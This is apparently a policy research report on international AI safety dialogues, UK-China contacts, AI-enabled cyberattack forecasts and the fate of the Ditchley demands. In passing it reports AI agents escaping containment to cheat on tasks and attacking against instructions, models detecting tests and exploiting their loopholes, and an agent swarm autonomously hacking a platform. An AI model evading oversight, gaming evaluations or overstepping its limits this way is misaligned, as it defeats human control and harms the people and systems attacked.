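| Issue | Ditchley, October 2023 | London, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main danger | Existential risk "in the coming decades" | Misuse of AI, with cyberattacks the threat "within the next year" |
| Where it comes from | Terrorists, systems that escape human control, weakened institutions | Terrorists, criminals and lone individuals; loss of control appears in one clause of the last paragraph |
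| What governments would know | Which models exist, through compulsory registration | What models can do, through national testing |
| Who sets the limits | Governments, as red lines | Governments and developers together, as thresholds |
| What happens at the limit | Shutdown of the system and every copy | Testing and a delay, "not necessarily permanent" |
| Open models | Registration of copies | Delayed release, and filtering of biological data |
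| Safety spending | One third of AI research budgets | "Sustained investment", with no figure |

The London proposals are more practical than the earlier ones but less strict. A regulator could start work on several of them without first solving a research problem, whereas Ditchley's demand that developers prove their systems safe required solving one. But the scientists dropped registration, independent audits and red lines, and let developers help set the thresholds that would bind them. Their position on open models also weakened in stages, from shutting down every copy at Ditchley to "levers to stem distribution" in Beijing and a delay in London.

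Comparing only the two British meetings exaggerates the change. The Ditchley scientists had already warned about terrorists using AI, and the Shanghai statement, nine months before London, was almost entirely about systems that deceive their makers. Each dialogue seems to have had its own theme, and London's was misuse. The scientists may also have thought officials would act sooner on a threat expected within the year.

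At least one of the conveners, Bengio, put uncontrolled AI ahead of misuse in his September address, *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*. He told the council that in recent months companies' AI agents had escaped containment to cheat on their tasks and had launched coordinated cyberattacks against instructions. An identity check would not stop such attacks, because there is no malicious customer to turn away. At a meeting alongside the General Assembly that month, Bengio argued that AI safety could not be reduced to cyber security, monitoring or rules about releasing models, according to *Experts warn about AI safety at UN forum* (2026), a *Manila Times* report. Those three measures make up a large part of the London programme. He thought them necessary, but expected that systems which kept improving without a solution to alignment would almost certainly get through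 human defences.

Three days after the London meeting ended, three American experts arrived in Shanghai to discuss loss of control. They concluded that there was a basis for structured dialogue, as they recounted in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Ahead of Beijing*.

### Is the one-year forecast coming true?

The scientists predicted that, on current trends, non-state actors with minimal capacity "will gain access to certain state-level cyberattack capabilities" within a year, or by about 19 April 2027. They added that significant damage was likely in the same period.

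The scientists were right to set a date, but the rest of their forecast is hard to score. "Certain" capabilities could mean just one. "State-level" covers everything from the best intelligence agencies to governments that are bad at hacking. Someone could gain access without carrying out an attack, so the forecast could come true without anyone noticing. Earlier in the same statement, the scientists wrote that far more people "can" already carry out attacks that once needed well-resourced groups, which comes close to saying that the forecast had already come true.

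Western officials soon made similar predictions. In June the Five Eyes agencies warned, "The timeline is not years, it is months." The NCSC's forecasts for particular kinds of attack are a little later. In June Horne expected hackers to be using AI to exploit known weaknesses at scale by 2028. NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026) also looks ahead to 2028, and The Jerusalem Post's *Britain should expect AI cyberattack in next two years, NCSC says* reported that the agency thought a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure using AI-powered malware "highly likely" by then. In British intelligence assessments, that phrase means a probability of roughly 80 to 90 per cent. The scientists' and the NCSC's forecasts are compatible, since the scientists were predicting when attackers would gain an ability and the NCSC was predicting when someone would successfully use a similar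 one.

By early November, officials had seen a surge in newly discovered weaknesses but no matching rise in attacks that exploited them, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). Horne expected the attacks to follow. He thought the danger came from old weaknesses that organisations had tolerated for too long and that AI could now find very quickly, and he did not think AI had invented new ways to attack.

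Three weeks later, in a blog post on 24 November, the NCSC described "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). People had attacked organisations in several sectors using AI agents with software originally designed for testing defences. The attacks had become faster, cheaper and more persistent. But none of the weaknesses they exploited was new, and the agency judged that the tools gave the attackers only what a typical attacker could already get.

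This supports the scientists' view of the trend, but so far it counts against their forecast about state-level abilities. It doesn't refute the forecast, which was about the least capable attackers, because the NCSC was comparing the tools with what a typical attacker has. If someone with almost no skill can now do what an ordinary criminal gang does, attacks require less skill than before, even though an expert would see nothing new in them. But not everybody would call an ordinary gang's abilities state-level.

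The post also described two ways attackers were getting AI, both of which bypass the London proposals. Some used "cheap, capable open models", against which the scientists had offered little except delay. Others bought access from illegal resellers, who can pass an identity check themselves and then sell the access.

A week later, on 1 December, NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) told organisations that progress in frontier models had changed their level of risk. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), two AI models had solved the hardest hacking exercise AISI had built, in which the designers had not planted a flaw for them to find. The NCSC called this "a significant step up in cyber capability" and advised organisations to put less of their equipment on the internet and to install security updates within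 hours.

The test is evidence about the strongest models in a laboratory, while the November post is about the cheaper ones that criminals use. If models as good as those two become openly available before April, or resellers get hold of them, the scientists will probably have been right. A well-run access scheme could prove them wrong.

The prediction of significant damage is harder to check because attacks were already common and costly. Hakmeh (2026), in the Chatham House article *Europe faces faster cyberattacks than ever*, found that attacks on Europe were becoming more frequent and damaging, and that AI had made it easier to become an attacker. But most attackers still relied on long-known weaknesses. Some of the damage would have happened without AI, and the total damage does not show how much.

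### What is unresolved before April 2027

The main open question is whether anyone without a government's backing has used AI to do something that only governments could do before. The scientists' examples were shutting down a country's hospitals or part of its power grid. The NCSC reported nothing like that in its November post. An agency would also have to work out who was responsible, which often takes months, so it might not be clear until well after the deadline whether an attack in March 2027 fulfilled the forecast.

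It is also unclear how much of the autumn's rise came from people who couldn't have attacked anyone before, and how much from experienced criminals working faster. Only a rise from the first group would show that the minimum skill needed for an attack had fallen. The NCSC's term for the people behind the attacks, "threat actors", covers both groups, as well as states.

The forecast for biology has no date, so April will not settle it.

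## What has the UK government done with China on AI safety since Bletchley?

The British government has included China in its work on describing the dangers of AI but not in its work on testing AI models. It has also held official talks with China about AI at least once, and perhaps twice. The published accounts of these contacts, most of which come from the Chinese side, contain nothing specific about extreme risks.

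### The International AI Safety Report

The report that governments commissioned from Bengio at Bletchley became the International AI Safety Report. Its first full edition came out in January 2025 and its second in February 2026. The report is the steadiest official link between Chinese scientists and the British government on extreme risks, though that link consists mostly of comments on drafts.

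China's government takes part in the *International AI Safety Report* by nominating a member of its Expert Advisory Panel. For the 2026 edition, 29 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD each nominated one member (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). The full text limits the panel's role to "technical feedback" and makes clear that its members endorse no policy (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Nominating a member therefore commits Beijing to nothing, which makes it easy for China to stay involved but limits what can be concluded from its participation.

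Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, the two Tsinghua scientists who helped convene the Ditchley meeting, are among the report's 24 Senior Advisers. Stuart Russell is also an adviser and Bengio is the chair, so all four Ditchley conveners have worked on the 2026 edition. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI is one of the writers. The advisers, the panel, and reviewers from companies and civil society comment on a consolidated draft, and the writers decide which comments to use. The advisers have no veto, and there is no public record of what Yao or Zhang suggested.

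AISI supplies most of the secretariat, with nine staff to five from Mila, a Montreal research institute. The Crown owns the copyright. British officials help to run a process in which a Chinese government nominee and two of China's most senior computer scientists comment on the dangers of AI. That is more than most Western governments do. But reviewers can send comments on a draft by email, and there is no evidence that AISI staff have discussed anything else with Yao or Zhang.

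The report's links with Chinese industry are much weaker. Eighteen companies reviewed the 2026 draft, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the South Korean company Naver, but none was Chinese. This is a serious omission, because Chinese companies make the best open models and the report has a section on managing such models. It isn't clear whether the writers asked any Chinese companies to review it.

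### What the two editions cover

The 2025 edition covered subjects ranging from biological and chemical attacks to copyright, privacy and damage to the environment, according to Ali in *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety*. For 2026 the writers narrowed the scope to "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI's abilities, and left the rest to others, including a new United Nations scientific panel. This brought the report closer to the scientists' agenda at IDAIS, although it still has sections on jobs and on AI used to manipulate people.

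The 2026 edition reports that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. It also cites growing evidence that criminals and state-linked groups were using AI in real cyberattacks. Both editions judged that the systems available at the time could not yet escape human control altogether, and found that experts disagreed about how likely this was to change.

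The official report's main concern was testing. It had become more common for models to tell a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. The scientists in Shanghai had raised the same problem in July 2025. An official report carries more weight with a ministry than a private statement does, even when some of the same people worked on both.

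The report describes an "evidence dilemma" without making recommendations. Governments that act early may entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait for proof may leave people exposed. The Ditchley scientists had already favoured acting early when they asked for compulsory registration and audits. Yao and Zhang could take that position as signatories and still help to describe the dilemma neutrally as advisers.

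An annual report also goes out of date quickly. In February 2026 the writers estimated that AI agents could reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. By the end of the year the leading models often finished work that would take a skilled person a day or more. Bengio's team had published two interim updates between the two editions because the field was moving fast.

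### The United States and the 2026 edition

The United States declined to back the 2026 edition, as reported. It is not among the countries that nominated panel members, and Bengio confirmed that the American government commented on earlier drafts but declined to sign the final version. The US Department of Commerce, which the 2025 edition had named, did not respond when asked why.

The US government may have objected to the report's content, or it may have been pulling out of international commitments in general, since it had left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization a month earlier. American academics and companies still contributed, so the report probably lost little expertise. The US government's absence matters more for the purpose of Bengio's report, which was to describe the dangers in a way that rival governments could both accept. China has a nominee on the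 panel and the United States doesn't, the opposite of the situation in Britain's other AI safety work.

### Testing without China

Six months after Bletchley, at the AI Seoul Summit, a group of leaders agreed to cooperate on the science of AI safety. The UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) lists ten countries and the European Union, the same group that had agreed the testing plan at Bletchley without China. China's exclusion was therefore settled by May 2024, whatever had happened to Wu Zhaohui's invitation on the second day at Bletchley.

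The leaders planned for their countries' safety institutes to share information about models' abilities and risks, exchange or jointly build tests, and monitor incidents. They also planned to make their testing methods compatible and develop an international network. They wanted to use the International AI Safety Report to align their policies "where appropriate". China could therefore help shape the report but had no say in the policies its rivals based on it.

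The International Network of AI Safety Institutes followed in November 2024 with ten initial members, including Kenya but not China, according to the American standards agency NIST. The members later renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The government told the House of Lords in January 2026 that Britain was a coordinator of the network, according to Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI*.

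The UK has good reasons to keep such work among allies. A thorough test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen contains dangerous questions and, worse, their answers. A test of hacking ability can reveal which weaknesses a country knows about. AISI also depends on American companies letting it examine their models, and they would probably be less willing if they thought the results might reach the Chinese government.

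The drawback is that neither side has much reason to trust the other's tests, and the London scientists' plan for national testing depends on that trust. British and Chinese testers could compare methods without exchanging dangerous material. They might start with how to tell whether a model has detected that it is being tested, since both countries have that problem.

It is unclear whether AISI has any working relationship with the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), China's counterpart to the safety institutes. AISI's publicised partnerships are with allies. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) describes a close one, which involves sharing information on the risks and abilities of frontier AI, coordinating tests, and possibly exchanging staff.

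Ministers have described the rest in general terms. In June 2026 the minister Baroness Lloyd told the Lords that Britain had "partnerships with national AI security institutes worldwide", according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Taken literally, that could include CnAISDA, but she did not name the institutes.

### Contact between the two governments

Under Rishi Sunak, the UK's known contact with China on AI took place mainly at the Bletchley and Seoul summits. Saqib Bhatti, a technology minister, defended it in the Commons on 23 May 2024, two days after the Seoul statement. He argued that AI crosses borders, so it was "really important for China to be in the room" (Parallel Parliament, *AI Seoul Summit*, 2024). The MP whose question he was answering was pleased that Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, had joined 15 other companies in signing safety commitments at Seoul,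 a summit Britain co-hosted. However, the Chinese government was not in the group that planned to test models.

Labour won the election that July, and Keir Starmer's government set out to repair relations with China more generally. Contacts became more frequent, and several had AI on the agenda. These contacts continued under Andy Burnham, who succeeded Starmer in 2026.

| Date | Contact | AI in the published account | Who published it |
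|---|---|---|---|
| 13 February 2025 | Foreign ministers' strategic dialogue, London | One of several areas for closer cooperation | China |
| 20 May 2025 | Officials' dialogue on AI, Beijing | Policy, global governance and help for developing countries | China |
| 11 November 2025 | Science ministers' commission, Beijing | Preparatory workshops covered data, climate and health | Both |
| 28–31 January 2026 | Starmer's visit to China | Xi Jinping wants joint research and industrial uses | China |
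| 20 May 2026 (doubtful) | Second officials' dialogue on AI, Beijing | Continued contact on global governance | Trade press |
| 2 June 2026 | Foreign ministers' strategic dialogue, Beijing | Britain is willing to deepen cooperation | China |
| 8 September 2026 | Telephone call between Burnham and Xi | Xi mentions technology in general | Both |

The officials' dialogue of May 2025 is the most important of these, because it was entirely about AI. Sun Xiaobo, head of the Chinese Foreign Ministry's arms control department, and Chris Jones, the British Foreign Office's director for science and technology, chaired it together. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *China and the UK Hold a Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists four Chinese ministries and agencies and, on the British side, the science, business and cabinet departments and the embassy. It does not list AISI, but AISI was part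 of the science department, so its staff could have attended under that name.

An arms control official chaired the meeting, so Beijing presumably saw AI as partly a security matter, but the Chinese account of the meeting is about development. The two sides agreed to keep in touch on global AI governance, help poorer countries build their capacity, and carry out the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 United Nations agreement. They also favoured the "sound, safe, and orderly development" of AI. These points are closer to what Wu said at Bletchley than to anything the scientists asked for. The account doesn't mention loss of control, weapons or model testing.

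British officials may well have raised those subjects, since China's two-paragraph summary contains what China wanted to publicise. Britain does not appear to have published its own account, so anyone trying to find out whether the two governments have discussed extreme risks has only China's.

The evidence for a second round is a brief item in a regulatory news service, MLex's *China, UK hold AI dialogue, back closer governance coordination* (2026). It describes a meeting in Beijing on 20 May 2026, exactly a year after the first, with the same two chairs and the same departments. These similarities make it look like an old statement with the wrong year attached, but MLex reported that the meeting took place on a Wednesday, which is right for 2026 and wrong for 2025, and gave Jones a different job title. A second round is quite possible, and a statement from the Foreign Office would settle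 whether it happened.

Foreign Secretary David Lammy also discussed AI with the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, in London in February 2025. CGTN (2025), a Chinese state broadcaster, reported that they agreed to cooperate more on energy, technology, AI and climate change. Earlier that week, Britain and the United States had refused to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit, according to Tech.co's *US and UK Fail To Sign AI Safety Declaration*. China signed it. The American vice-president had warned in Paris that partnering with "authoritarian" governments "never pays off in the long term".

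The word "AI" in these lists does not necessarily refer to safety. During Starmer's visit in January 2026, Xi proposed business cooperation, calling for joint research and industrial applications in AI, renewable energy and the life sciences, according to CGTN's *Beyond differences*. The ministers who went with Starmer were Peter Kyle, the business secretary, and Lucy Rigby, a Treasury minister, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister visit to China* (2026). The House of Commons Business and Trade Committee lists ten agreements from the trip, on subjects including food safety, organised crime and sport, and none of them concerns AI.

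British accounts of the same contacts emphasised other subjects. The UK government's *PM meeting with Chinese Premier Li Qiang* (2026) highlighted trade in services and Starmer's commitment to national security. When Burnham telephoned Xi in September, Xi proposed working together on technology, education, healthcare and finance. The parts of Downing Street's account quoted in Reuters' *Xi tells UK's Burnham they have more common interests than differences* (2026) mentioned growth, Ukraine, Hong Kong and human rights.

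Domestic politics is the most likely explanation. When Patrick Vallance, the science minister, went to Beijing in November 2025, an alleged spying plot in Westminster was straining relations, according to Times Higher Education's *Vallance targets ‘mutually beneficial’ research with China trip* (2025). Vallance could defend work on climate and health as useful and fairly harmless, but scientific cooperation on AI would have been much harder to defend, and publicising it would have invited criticism like Liz Truss's letter before Bletchley. The Chinese government can use a public list of shared technologies as evidence that American pressure hasn't isolated it.

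The same caution may explain why a Treasury letter from January 2025 didn't mention any contact with China. A peer had asked about AI governance during a Lords debate on Britain's economic dialogue with China. Livermore (2025), in *FST letter on AI governance*, replied with a full page on AISI, its agreement with its American counterpart, Bletchley, the Paris summit and a European convention.

Security disputes also interrupt the cooperation. In November 2026 China's foreign ministry objected to an NCSC judgement that China was "highly likely" to use AI frequently for hacking by 2028. Spokesperson Mao Ning argued that such claims damaged "the UK's credibility in global cooperation on AI safety governance", according to Global Times' *China expresses ‘serious concern’ over UK's unfounded ‘cyber challenge’ claims* (2026). Ministers can't set hostile states aside as the London scientists can,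 because their job includes protecting the country from Chinese hackers.

### Has the government backed the scientists' dialogues?

There is no sign that ministers have publicly endorsed the dialogues, and IDAIS does not appear to have come up in Parliament, though ministers had opportunities to mention it. In 2024, Bhatti answered a question about keeping China "in the tent" that mentioned Zhipu AI, whose chief executive had signed the scientists' red lines in Beijing two months earlier. Bhatti talked about what the companies had promised and did not mention the scientists.

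In June 2026, two months after the London dialogue, a peer told Baroness Lloyd that any international agreement depended on Chinese and American willingness. The minister could have mentioned that Chinese and American scientists had just agreed on something in London, but she talked instead about British computing power and a fund for British AI.

China also had little part in the government's plans that spring. On 28 April, nine days after the London meeting ended, the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, announced that Britain would work on AI security with other "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada (Reuters, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026). The aim was to gain influence over a technology that the United States and China dominate.

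No British public body is known to have funded the dialogues. None of the people working in Britain who signed the first four statements was a serving official, though officials could have attended without signing.

When Lammy went to Beijing in October 2024, Singer (2024), a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, urged Britain to talk to China about AI safety, citing the consensus statements from the scientists' dialogues. The officials' dialogue took place seven months later. Singer may have had some influence, but Labour was already reopening talks with China on many subjects and would probably have included AI anyway.

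The lack of endorsement is hard to interpret. Officials may never have thought much about IDAIS, or they may have read every statement and kept quiet on purpose, because publicity from British ministers would make it harder for Chinese scientists to attend as private individuals. The second explanation seems slightly more likely, because AISI has worked with all four Ditchley conveners on the International AI Safety Report and almost certainly knows about their work on IDAIS.

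### The Manchester Compact

Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027, and Burnham wants the group to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. *We need to draw a line in the sand*, published by the Prime Minister's Office on 30 November 2026, gives the central principle as "humans must always retain control over AI systems". Burnham fears that AI systems will soon be able to improve themselves with little or no human involvement. Several of the proposed guardrails resemble what the scientists wanted at Ditchley, including independent expert checks on developers' work and quick reporting of incidents by developers. The proposals do not include red lines or compulsory shutdown.

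Burnham attributed these concerns to conversations with AISI and the heads of AI companies, and didn't mention the scientists' dialogues or China. But Britain can't leave China out this time. Unlike the Seoul group, which had only friendly governments, the G20 includes both China and the United States and normally works by consensus. Britain needs the support of both, as Krasodomski (2026) argued in *How the UK should push for safer AI* for Chatham House.

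China still takes part in the International AI Safety Report, has held official talks with Britain on AI and says it wants new rules, though it wants them made at the United Nations. AISI's closest partners are American companies, but the US government has already withdrawn from the report. A text that suits Beijing, which emphasises development, could easily be too weak to deal with self-improving AI, and a stricter one might satisfy neither government.

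AISI is due to publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Burnham has also offered AISI's expertise to "other countries", without saying whether China is one of them.

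## What have the talks changed?

The talks may have contributed to a few official decisions, most plausibly in China, but nobody has shown that they changed any. Many other people were calling for the same measures as the scientists, so a government that later adopted one may not have known about the talks at Ditchley.

### How to tell influence from coincidence

Anyone who claims that the dialogues shaped a policy should be able to answer five questions.

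| Question | What the answer can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Did the idea come up in the talks before officials adopted it? | Whether the talks could have been the source | Scientists and officials may both have read the same earlier paper |
| Does the official text echo the scientists' text? | Whether the people who drafted it knew the statement | Stock phrases such as "human control" turn up everywhere |
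| Did participants have access to the officials who wrote the policy? | Whether the idea had a route | Governments consult famous scientists because they are famous |
| Do officials say the talks mattered? | Direct evidence, if they name an idea | Praise may be politeness, and silence may be discretion |
| Would it have happened anyway? | How much credit is left for the talks | Nobody can rerun history, so the answer is a judgement |

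An unusual detail, such as the trade proposal that linked the Beijing statement to Trager's research, is better evidence of influence than a popular idea. A promise to keep AI under human control does not show who influenced it, because almost everyone who writes about AI wants that.

Officials' silence is weak evidence that the talks had no influence. R. David Edelman, who served in the American government before joining the Track II dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua run, told Brookings that such talks are useful partly because governments keep "total deniability" about the results. Officials who borrow an idea on those terms have reason not to say so. If someone starts by giving a 20 per cent chance that a dialogue influenced a policy, and thinks officials would hide any influence 95 per cent of the time, hearing nothing from officials should lower that estimate only to about 19 per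 cent.

### The official talks of 2026

Ryan Hass, who directs Brookings' China centre, called the official China-US talks in Geneva in May 2024 "shambolic" because the two sides arrived expecting different agendas. *China-US launch AI dialogue*, in Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China, was more positive and credited the talks with an agreement later that year on keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons.

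Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to restart the talks when Trump visited Beijing on 13–15 May 2026. China's foreign ministry gave no details. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the aim was to stop powerful models from spreading to non-state actors, and thought talks could begin within four to eight weeks.

Bessent was too optimistic, and did not announce the dialogue until 20 September, after meeting the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York. Bessent also proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the Americans kept export controls on chips out of the discussion. By 26 September both governments had agreed to set up the channel, and Xinhua reported in *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) that the next round would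 be in November. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent added that the two sides expected to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent reported that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not launch major military operations by itself, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The news aggregator BigGo Finance also reported an agreement on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, in *US, China Leaders Agree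 on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), but the phrase is too vague to show how much they agreed.

It isn't clear whether officials held the promised November round as a separate meeting. Two days before Shenzhen, neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

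### Where did the incident channel come from?

The incident channel is a good case for the five questions, because it is fairly specific and the scientists had asked for something similar.

The scientists proposed the idea well before governments agreed to it. At Ditchley in 2023, they wanted governments to track AI incidents. In Venice a year later, they wanted national safety authorities to commit to reporting them, according to FAR AI's announcement, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*. But Washington and Moscow had set up a hotline in 1963, so suggesting one for a new danger was not a big step.

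The wording suggests that other people influenced the official agenda. Xinhua's report describes the channel in one sentence, with nothing like the contingency plan, tripwires or minimum standards of the Venice text. The closest match to the agenda is a proposal by Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, who is Edelman's counterpart in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue. On 12 May, the day before Trump's visit began, Xiao suggested "communication mechanisms for AI-related incidents" and technical exchanges on evaluating models, according to AI Safety in China. By November both were on the official agenda. Xiao worried that one country might mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack, and Bessent gave a similar reason, to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". Cai Cuihong of Fudan University made a similar proposal two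 days after Xiao, so the idea was probably common among Chinese specialists by then.

Xiao's centre also had better access to officials than IDAIS. Its leader, Fu Ying, is a former vice-minister of foreign affairs. On the American side, Hass had helped to run Xi's previous state visit to Washington. IDAIS has some of the same access in China, and Fu took part in its Shanghai meeting. But most of its American members are professors with no obvious link to Bessent's Treasury. Edelman himself thought a Track II could never have more access than a Track I.

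Neither government appears to have credited any unofficial dialogue with the idea, and for the reasons Edelman gave, that does not count for much.

The strongest evidence against the scientists' influence is that both governments had an obvious reason to act anyway. In April the American company Anthropic gave a limited group access to Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking ability. In DigiChina's forum of specialists, *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society attributed the momentum before the May summit at least partly to this release. Chinese officials first suspected that Mythos was American hype, then began to worry that American firms would have such tools while Chinese networks were exposed to them. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Bessent had already warned that AI could be used to attack American banks at scale.

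In July a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents, acting autonomously, hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open models. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, linked incidents like this to growing demand for common safety standards. The treasury secretary could easily have thought of an alert system because of the hack, without the two-year-old statement from Venice.

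The channel would therefore probably exist without IDAIS. If unofficial talks did shape it, the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, which no British institution runs, is more likely to have done so. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* counts twelve rounds since October 2019, with delegations of nearly 40 experts. Their most tangible product is a glossary that gives American and Chinese definitions of terms about AI and national security side by side. That is a small result for seven years of talks, though it addresses the kind of confusion that *anquan* causes. The Berggruen Institute helps to fund the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue and also hosted IDAIS in Venice.

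Several other channels were open at the same time, and officials who picked up an idea from one of them might not remember which. The National Committee on American Foreign Policy, a New York think tank, held its annual US–China Track II just ahead of the May summit, according to Thornton and Sparkman's *The U.S.-China Relationship Heads Toward Stabilization* (2026). In August, a Track 1.5 dialogue in Beijing brought Chinese agencies together with the Asia Society, with AI on the agenda (MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation*, 2026). Unofficial talks had also run beside official ones in 2024, when American and Chinese experts met in Thailand at about the time of the Geneva round. People involved previewed the Thailand meeting in DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024).

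### What became of the Ditchley demands?

Four of the Ditchley demands are specific enough to follow. As far as published rules show, this is where they stood in December 2026.

| Demand | UK | EU | China | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory registration | None | Developers must notify the European Commission of models that took the most computing power to train | Providers must register generative AI before offering it to the public | Trump revoked Biden's reporting requirement in January 2025 |
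| Independent audits | AISI tests models by agreement with developers | Testing is compulsory for the strongest models; outside evaluators come under a voluntary code | Security assessments, mostly of content | No general federal duty; California's 2025 law makes large developers publish safety plans |
| Red lines with shutdown | Burnham has proposed a principle of human control | Bans on certain uses; the Commission can order a model's withdrawal | Leaders call human control a red line, without legal thresholds | No general rule; a ban on one model, later eased |
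| One third of research spending on safety | No | No | No | No |

China has come closest to compulsory registration. Brian Tse, chief executive of Concordia AI, said all generative models there had to be registered before deployment, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency. But the Chinese rules took effect in August 2023, two months before the Ditchley meeting, so the meeting can't have inspired them. They also serve a different purpose, as their safety assessments concentrate on politically sensitive content, according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025). And because the rules cover services for the public, a company could build a dangerous model for its own use without registering it, which the Ditchley scientists wanted to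 prevent.

The European Parliament voted in June 2023 to make developers register general-purpose models. EU negotiators settled the rules on these models that December, less than six weeks after the scientists published their Ditchley statement, and developers must now notify the Commission of any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Biden's reporting requirement came a day before the statement. Registration was therefore already under way in three of the four places before the scientists asked for it.

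The case that the talks had influence is stronger for independent audits, at least in Europe. The Commission's voluntary code for developers of the most capable models, published in July 2025, commits them to bring in outside evaluators in many cases. Bengio, who convened the Ditchley meeting, chaired one of the groups that drafted the code, and this commitment is close to what he had signed there. But audits were a standard proposal in AI policy long before October 2023, and the Commission would have wanted a Turing Award winner even if he had not attended the meeting. In Britain, testing still depends on developers' consent, and Burnham did not credit the scientists when he proposed independent expert checks.

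Chinese officials were also talking about human control and shutdown before Ditchley. In July 2023 Zhang Jun, China's ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council that people must keep "the ability to press the stop button at critical moments". The quotation is in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence. Premier Li Qiang called human control over AI a red line at Davos in January 2024, according to AI Safety in China. This was after Ditchley and before the scientists drew up their list in Beijing. The shared phrase is weak evidence that either influenced the other, because Chinese officials call many limits red lines, including the minimum area of farmland the country must keep.

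The European Union comes closest to having a legal power to shut models down. Under its AI Act as passed, from August 2026 the Commission can make a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, though a recall cannot remove copies of open models that people have already downloaded. The Act bans some uses of AI, such as social scoring, but not abilities such as self-replication. In 2026 the United States acted against one model, Mythos. By early July the *South China Morning Post*, Chow's newspaper, reported that Washington had eased a ban it had imposed because officials feared the model would help hackers. That ban, a response to one product, came closer to the scientists' shutdown than any red line did.

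In September 2025, more than 200 public figures, including senior staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, took up the demand for red lines and called on governments to agree on them internationally by the end of 2026 (MLex's *Global 'red lines' on AI essential, say industry leaders, politicians, laureates*, 2025). With less than four weeks left, governments are not close to such an agreement. The Shenzhen understanding on military decisions comes closest, but it covers only two countries and a subject the scientists have mostly avoided.

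No government or leading developer appears to have adopted the one-third spending target, which would have been the easiest demand to trace because the figure is distinctive. The nearest commitment came from OpenAI, which promised in July 2023 to devote a fifth of its computing power to controlling superhuman AI, but disbanded the team responsible ten months later.

The signatories could have met the target themselves. Zhang Peng, who runs Zhipu AI, signed the Beijing statement that repeated the target. A published figure from his company would have been very good evidence that signing changed something, but the company does not appear to have published one.

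### Who claims the talks worked?

Ya-Qin Zhang, who helped convene every dialogue, has made the boldest claim about the talks' influence. In the organisers' press release for the Venice meeting, he called the IDAIS statements "a critical and credible source of references for many governments", including China's. Zhang is well placed to know what Chinese officials read, but he was praising his own project and gave no example of a policy or a sentence that came from IDAIS.

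Zhang's claim still has some substance. "References" could mean only that officials kept the statements on file, which is easy to believe. He may also have had a particular document in mind, because China's national committee for cyber security standards published its first AI Safety Governance Framework the day after the Venice meeting ended.

The ITU, a United Nations agency, has less to gain than Zhang from claiming that the talks had influence. It wrote in its 2025 report that Track II texts such as the Ditchley statement "have informed subsequent official (Track 1) negotiations". But it doesn't name the negotiations, and it cites a research paper proposing topics for US–China dialogues, which is an odd source for a claim about what past statements achieved. When the report came out, the US and Chinese governments had held only the Geneva round. If the scientists' texts informed that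 meeting, its outcome is weak evidence of their value.

Brookings claims less for its own dialogue. Its staff wrote in their introduction to Edelman's interview that Track II talks shape "policy discussions", which is easier to defend than the claim that they shape policy.

### China's safety association

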